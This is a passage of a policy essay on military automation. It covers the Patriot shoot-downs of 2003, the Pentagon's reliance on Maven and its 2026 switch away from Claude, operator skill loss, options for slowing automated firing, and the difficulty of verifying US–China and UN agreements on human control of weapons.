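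That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for an operator to work through each step. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system. It kept using the automatic mode but cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this, but persuaded nobody.

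On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) blamed a long series of failures. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had failed without its crew knowing, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

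The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. By the ministry's account, they launched the missile themselves. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew took part in the decision, but they had little information beyond the computer's classification. Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

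Some commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired, so units put their launchers on standby and left the computers in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

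The standby order had required a human decision before the computer could launch, but this safeguard failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what "ready" would do.

### What the Army changed and what it didn't

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can answer a request to fire. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

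The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But it found the "largely automatic" way of operating poorly suited to a war with 41,000 friendly flights and only those nine missiles. Two of the 11 targets Patriot fired on were friendly aircraft, which is 18 percent of its engagements, though only about one in 20,500 friendly flights. The board wanted more control for operators, better identification signals, and protected routes home for aircraft.

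The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that it does the same job as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. His team also tested training built around repeated practice with difficult cases, and got good results. Units could then buy the trial's equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

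The Army also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they became experts. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report found that crews preparing for a software test in 2005 and 2006 completed their training events without meeting the performance objectives. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it hadn't made the courses much longer. Hawley wrote that crews in tests still made similar mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script.

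Some of the improvement came from better machines. Newer software removes false tracks caused by electronic attack and can give operators more information about what a target is, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization*. Human approval is more useful with such software because operators can check the classification against this information.

The coalition was able to slow Patriot down in 2003 mainly because Iraq put so little pressure on it. The National Interest's *Fact*, an article about pilots' fear of Patriot, notes that Iraqi jets never counter-attacked. The coalition hadn't assigned Patriot to shoot down aircraft, so waiting for permission to fire on them did almost no harm. Waiting could have been very harmful against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more that Patriot had to stop. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder,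 with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. In such a war, the Air Force might have to choose between losing a few of its own pilots and letting missiles through.

### Depending on Maven

Patriot crews could go back to a semi-automatic mode, but a headquarters that switched off Maven might have nothing comparable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. All the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, use it. The department is now extending it to supply chains, budgets and the readiness of forces, so switching it off would affect much more than targeting.

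Even if the old systems still work, most of the people who ran them have gone. In exercises, 20 people with Maven matched 2,000 without it. If the same ratio held in a war, a staff sized for Maven but using the old methods would get through about 10 targets a day instead of 1,000. That would probably have prolonged the campaign against Iran, and it might mean losing to an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait.

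Stanley isn't planning for a return to earlier practice. He told the same audience that the way the department has always done things is "the most risky course of action".

### Replacing Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove one important part of its AI, Anthropic's model Claude, which it had been using on classified networks, including inside Maven. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said no vendor could "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

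In late February, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed six months for a handover (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours, according to Scientific American. But replacing the model was much slower than signing a contract, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war on Iran, which began the next day (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

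On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake. By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Replacing them had taken just over seven months, more than a month longer than Hegseth allowed.

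A judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two designations of Anthropic unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

It is harder to say whether the new models are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to say the change went well. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. They also cited reports of a struggle to remove Claude from critical systems, but those reports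 date from March.

The episode suggests that a large military can change its AI supplier in well under a year, even during a war, which makes dependence on one company less of a concern. But the department replaced one set of models with another, so it never had to find out whether its staff could do the work without AI models.

### How people lose the skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise a machine may be unable to take over from it. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the machine and step in when it fails. But the operator's skill fades without practice, and a failure tends to be an unusual situation that needs more skill than routine work. A more reliable machine therefore gives the operator less practice, so its owner has to spend more on training.

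Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system can do it well because they learned the job by hand, which their successors never did. If a third of a headquarters staff leaves each year, only about 13 percent of those who worked without the software remain after five years. A test of reversal in the first year could therefore make it look much easier than it will be later.

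An operator can also lose track of the situation within a single shift. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 shoot-downs, described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More practice may not fix this, because nobody can stay alert for long when nothing happens.

Newer measurements suggest that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Even the pilots who rarely practised could still handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A targeting officer's job looks much more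 like these mental tasks than like handling an aircraft.

Doctors may lose some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Nobody has published a similar before-and-after measurement for officers who use Maven, although the military could make one cheaply.

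### Delaying what can't be undone

A state could let its machines search, sort and plan at full speed but require a pause before any strike. If a headquarters strikes 1,000 fixed targets a day, holding each one for 30 minutes would delay the first strike by half an hour but leave the daily total unchanged. About 21 targets would be waiting at any moment, so 21 teams working around the clock could check each one for the full half-hour. Without those teams, the pause would delay strikes without adding any checks.

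The delay can let mobile launchers escape, and there is no time for it when a missile is about to hit a ship. It also binds only the state that adopts it, whereas the five-second trading pause of 2010 stopped every buyer and seller at once. And commanders can waive it, as they reportedly did with the database warnings before the Minab strike.

A state can lose less time by delaying only the doubtful cases. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, suggests forces could act at once on identifications the software makes with high confidence, send medium-confidence ones to a person and gather more information on the rest. White (2026), of the US Army War College, would have commanders demand near-certainty in a tense crisis short of war and accept less certainty in a fast defensive battle. White also wants systems to hold back automatically when their confidence is low.

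These rules make sense if the software can detect when it might be wrong. But the Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that sent only doubtful cases to a person might well have allowed that shot. White accepts that an enemy could feed false data into the sensors, which could deliberately cause the software to make errors with high confidence.

### Limiting where and when machines may fire

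Limiting where or for how long a weapon can operate automatically doesn't slow it within those limits. If Patriot crews in 2003 had used the automatic mode only during the nine missile attacks, for ten minutes each, it would have been on for 90 minutes of a 30-day campaign, or 0.2 percent of the time, and most friendly flights would not have been exposed to it. But crews would have needed enough warning to switch it on, and the limit wouldn't have prevented the shootdown of the F/A-18, because the crews believed a missile attack was under way.

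Area limits fail when the people who draw them don't talk to the people they affect. The Tornado followed the published route home, but the planners hadn't properly allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. An enemy who learns the boundaries can also attack from outside them. A commander under pressure may keep extending a six-hour authorization until it is permanent in practice.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, prefers a more flexible arrangement in which human authority shifts with the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation. This could preserve speed where it matters most. But the F/A-18's pilot died because an officer lost track of what the system would do next, and that mistake seems more likely if the division of authority keeps changing. A few fixed modes that every officer has memorized may be safer,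 even if they are sometimes too slow.

### Practising without the system

Military staffs can practice working without the software in peacetime, when the extra time doesn't slow them in battle. Working by hand one day in twenty would take up 5 percent of a staff's working time and show how much slower the staff is without the software. A government should know this before it promises to take decisions back. White proposes a smaller version, in which commanders pick machine-made plans at random and have their staff reconstruct the reasoning by hand. Kreps would give several units the same AI output and compare what they do with it.

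Practice can preserve skill, but it can't make up for having 20 people instead of 2,000. Hawley adds that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to step in. Crews that repeat the same drill may also come to handle surprises as badly as the software does. Exercises therefore work best when the people running them are free to surprise the staff, and when officers stay in their jobs long enough to learn from them.

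### Forces that can wait

A state can also arrange its forces so that responding slowly does less harm. In the two-state model, this is the change that makes holding back safer whatever the rival does. Suppose an air force keeps 100 aircraft at two bases, and ten missiles can destroy everything at a base. Twenty missiles can then destroy the whole force, so its commander has to react before they land. If the aircraft are spread evenly over ten bases, twenty missiles destroy only 20 of them, and the commander can spend an hour finding out what happened with 80 aircraft left. Missile submarines similarly help nuclear weapons survive an attack, which made it safer to narrow Eisenhower's advance orders.

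Spreading aircraft across more bases adds more expense than delay, since ten bases need ten sets of fuel, crews and defences. It also doesn't help when the target can't be moved or needs protection immediately. Taiwan can disperse its aircraft, but it can't move the beaches where an invading force might land, and a port city gains little from a counter-attack an hour after missiles hit it. Better AI tracking could also help an enemy find dispersed aircraft, as it could with mobile missile launchers.

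Spreading forces out can create a new reason to delegate. A small unit far from headquarters may lose contact, so its commander has to give it authority in advance or accept that it won't fight if it is cut off. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in roughly this position. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had to decide without seeing most of the sky around them.

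## Whether rivals can agree to keep decisions slow

A state that slows its forces down by itself takes on all the risk of being slower than its rival. If both slow down, neither falls behind, but they would need an agreement, and each would want to know whether the other was keeping it.

### A setting that outsiders can't see

An armed boat that needs an officer's approval for every shot looks exactly like one that doesn't. The hull, radar and gun are the same, and the difference may be one line in a configuration file. A foreign inspector allowed aboard to read that file would learn only what the setting was at the time of the visit, and in a crisis the owner could change it by radio on every boat at once.

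Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a class of missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Inspectors could not use a detector to tell whether a boat is in automatic mode, because the mode gives off nothing to measure.

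Interpretability research, the study of how a neural network reaches its outputs, might one day show what a military model tends to do. Fujimoto and Benz think the field is too immature to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Even perfect interpretability wouldn't show whether an officer has to approve a shot, because that depends on the permissions around the model, which the owner can change without touching the model itself.

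Governments also haven't agreed on what they would be checking. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, found little clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "human control". Two governments could honestly report having a human in the loop even if one gives its officers 20 minutes per target and the other 20 seconds.

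Reaction times offer a partial test of whether a state has delegated firing decisions to software. If a boat returns fire within two seconds, no officer approved the shot. But a 30-second delay doesn't prove that an officer did, because software can wait too. An observer could therefore catch some states that had delegated, but could never confirm that a state hadn't. Outside exercises, the evidence would also come too late, after the boat had fired.

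### What a rival could watch instead

States could instead limit things that are visible from outside and take time to change. How useful such a limit is depends on how much notice it gives:

notice = time needed to break the limit − time needed to detect the breach

Suppose countries A and B agree to keep their armed boats 500 km from the disputed island instead of letting them patrol 6 km apart. At 40 km per hour, a boat needs 12.5 hours to reach the island. If B's satellites and patrol aircraft spot A's boats within three hours of their leaving, B has at least 9.5 hours' notice. By contrast, changing a software setting takes seconds, and B may not detect the change until a boat fires.

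| What a rival could observe | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where uncrewed weapons operate | Whether they could start a fight within minutes | How they decide to fire once they are there |
| How many there are | How large an accidental exchange could become | Existing weapons that new software has made automatic |
| Alert levels, such as whether weapons are loaded | How soon a force could fire | Anything about systems that always have to be ready, such as missile defences |
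| Test records | Whether the owner has practised automatic firing, and how often it went wrong | Secret tests, and the settings used in a real crisis |

Test records would reveal the most about the software, so states are unlikely to share them in full. A log of the objects that a boat misidentified would show an enemy how to fool it. A state could more safely share its testing procedures or invite observers to an exercise. Rivals can count each other's ships and large boats, but counting works poorly for small drones, which fit in a warehouse. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that AI itself is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

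Checks don't have to be perfect to be worth having. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has delegated, and its checks would catch a delegating rival half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 18 percent

which is below the 25 percent at which suspicion alone led the states in the model to delegate. If the state had started at 60 percent, the same clean result would leave it at 43 percent, and it would still delegate. Weak checks therefore help rivals who already have some trust in each other much more than those who have very little.

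If a state gains by delegating military decisions to AI whatever its rival does, an agreement to keep decisions slow has to remove the gain from cheating. The obvious punishment is for the other side to delegate too. It could do so quickly, since it too would only have to change a setting, so the cheat's advantage might last only minutes or hours. The prospect of this punishment would discourage cheating in a competition that lasts for years, but it wouldn't deter a government that expects to win in the first hour.

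### Taking the bombers off alert in 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union once slowed part of their nuclear forces without negotiating a treaty. Since the late 1950s, the US Air Force had kept some bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off within about 15 minutes. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the bombers would stand down and their weapons would go into storage. He also took 450 land-based missiles off alert, all of a type the United States already planned to scrap. Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet heavy bombers would stand down too, along with 503 missiles.

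Each government could watch for signs that the other was returning its bombers to alert. A bomber on alert stands near a runway with its weapons aboard and its crew close by. To put one back on alert, ground crews have to take the weapons out of storage and load them, which takes hours and involves vehicles and guards that a satellite may photograph. Satellites might miss one bomber being loaded, but probably not dozens at several bases.

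Bush and Gorbachev also had unusually good reasons to do this. The Cold War was ending, and a failed coup in Moscow that August had made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. Both countries had missile submarines that could retaliate, so a slower bomber force left neither exposed. Gorbachev gave up less than the numbers suggest because the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had not usually kept its bombers loaded and ready.

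A later agreement limited only a software setting. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check whether the other had done it, and crews could restore the old targets in minutes or less. The agreement was a friendly gesture, but it would have given neither president any warning of an attack.

A promise to keep a person in the loop resembles the 1994 agreement more than the 1991 one. For an agreement closer to the 1991 one, A and B could store the missiles for their uncrewed boats on land, so that arming the boats takes hours and a rival can see it happening. They couldn't do the same with a ship's missile defences, which may have 31 seconds to work. States can most easily agree to slow the forces they don't need in the first minutes of a war.

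### What leaders have promised about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement in the Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, so the American account isn't the only evidence of the pledge.

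The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi not to give AI control over nuclear weapons required little of either country. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement didn't come from concern that either side was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called it a good place to start. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president who decides within minutes, based on a briefing summarised by a language model, would be keeping the promise. A government with a system like Perimeter would arguably be keeping it too, since most accounts say that Perimeter left the last decision to an officer in a bunker.

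The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they committed to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence, where Shanahan thinks AI is most likely to creep in. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul adopted similar language, also without legal force, but China didn't sign (Fortune, 2024). Two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima. China may have had other objections to the Seoul document, which dealt with military AI as a whole.

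Russia has made no comparable pledge. Rendall and colleagues cite the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, for several states' assurances. But they doubt that every nuclear power would honor such assurances, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, these promises are easiest to make for the states least tempted to automate.

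### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Xi and Donald Trump added two channels for discussing AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, but neither limits what a military may do. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

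In a crisis like the one near the island, A could use an incident channel to send B the drone's log, though not in time to stop an exchange that ends in 40 seconds. It is unclear from the published wording whether "AI incidents" include military ones. The two armed forces have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as speeding up existing work.

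Such a channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. B might also ignore A's log, or suspect that A had forged it. The two militaries could make the log harder to dismiss by agreeing in advance on how each would record and share such data.

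A wider promise may have followed in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC after the trip, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) printed his words. But he gave at least two versions:

- People should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

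The first version would rule out the automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis, if "involved" means approving each shot. The second would allow almost everything that proponents of this argument warn about. Lacey's war between swarms would satisfy it, because people decide whether to start the war. The armed boats would probably satisfy it too, since returning fire with two missiles wouldn't count as a major operation.

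Nobody outside the talks can tell which version is right, because the agreement appeared in no written statement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

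Trump has shown little interest in going further. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported during the same trip that he had rejected global rules for AI. But he could consistently oppose global regulation and still want a narrow military promise between two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

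### The talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind more countries, but governments have discussed one for well over a decade without starting to negotiate it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Scharre, who has taken part in the discussions, told the Carnegie Council that this rule left it an open question whether countries would reach agreement at all.

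The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries proposed starting them: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

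After an all-night session, the UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed on 21 November only "to elaborate by consensus" a possible accord by 2028, which might not be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

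Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, whereas JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), blamed both Russia and the United States. ABC News explained that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. Russia has also argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and American diplomats have argued that more precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The argument about civilians deserves a serious answer, but it could support new rules on accuracy and testing as easily as it supports having none.

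The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the current convention, as Canada did with landmines in 1997 after talks under that convention had produced only limited rules. Most of the world joined the landmine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the countries closest to it could come under the same pressure to leave.

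Even a strong treaty might leave much of the problem unaddressed. The proposals concern weapons that kill without human control. They might not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, or how many seconds an officer spends looking at each target. States could add a minimum review time, but outsiders would again be unable to see whether officers followed it.

### Rules for encounters between machines

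Rivals could also regulate how a machine behaves near the other side's forces instead of how it decides. Such rules are a type of confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their ships.

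The American and Soviet navies agreed to keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, to signal their movements, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Their officers also met every year to go over incidents, usually without publicity. Sean Lynn-Jones judged in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreement had helped make serious incidents rarer. But it didn't stop deliberate ones. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to the American ships' route.

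Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Its advantage is that each side could check much of it by radar. B can see whether A's boat stays 5 km away, even though it can't see whether an officer controls the boat.

The wording would have to change, though, because the 1972 agreement set no fixed distance and relied on captains to judge what was safe, whereas programmers need a number. If A announces that its boats will fire at anything within 2 km, B's crews are less likely to come that close by accident, but B also learns that it can harass A's boats from 2.1 km without being fired on.

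In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution tested ideas of this kind in a tabletop exercise. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario as a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. An American carrier group goes to support the Philippines, and both superpowers have deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and drones. Existing rules fit such craft badly because some require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat can't have, and others apply only to crewed ships and aircraft.

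The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or broke them after agreeing. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, gave three reasons. The rules would change little for the United States, which would probably program its craft that way anyway. Announcing them would put pressure on Beijing. And American craft would at least not add to the confusion if Chinese craft operated dangerously.

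The last reason is the strongest. Suppose each side's craft make four dangerous mistakes a year, and the rules cut that to one. If only the United States adopts them, the total falls from eight to five. If China does too, it falls to two. America gains from its own restraint whatever China does, but it can't count on such a gain when it gives up speed. The first reason also limits this gain, because rules that America would have followed anyway can't prevent many American mistakes. They would then mainly affect what China expects.

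*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also recommends self-imposed limits, because agreements on AI are so hard to verify. But Shugart's case for acting alone is strongest for rules about distance and signalling, which don't require anyone to wait longer before firing.

Rules about distance can give an officer time to act, though they can't make either side keep an officer in charge. In the exchange near the island, B's boat shot down A's drone within three seconds of the drone's swerve, but B's officer needed 30 seconds to understand the alarm. If both sides had kept their drones 20 km from each other's boats, a drone flying at 200 km per hour would have taken six minutes to reach B's boat.
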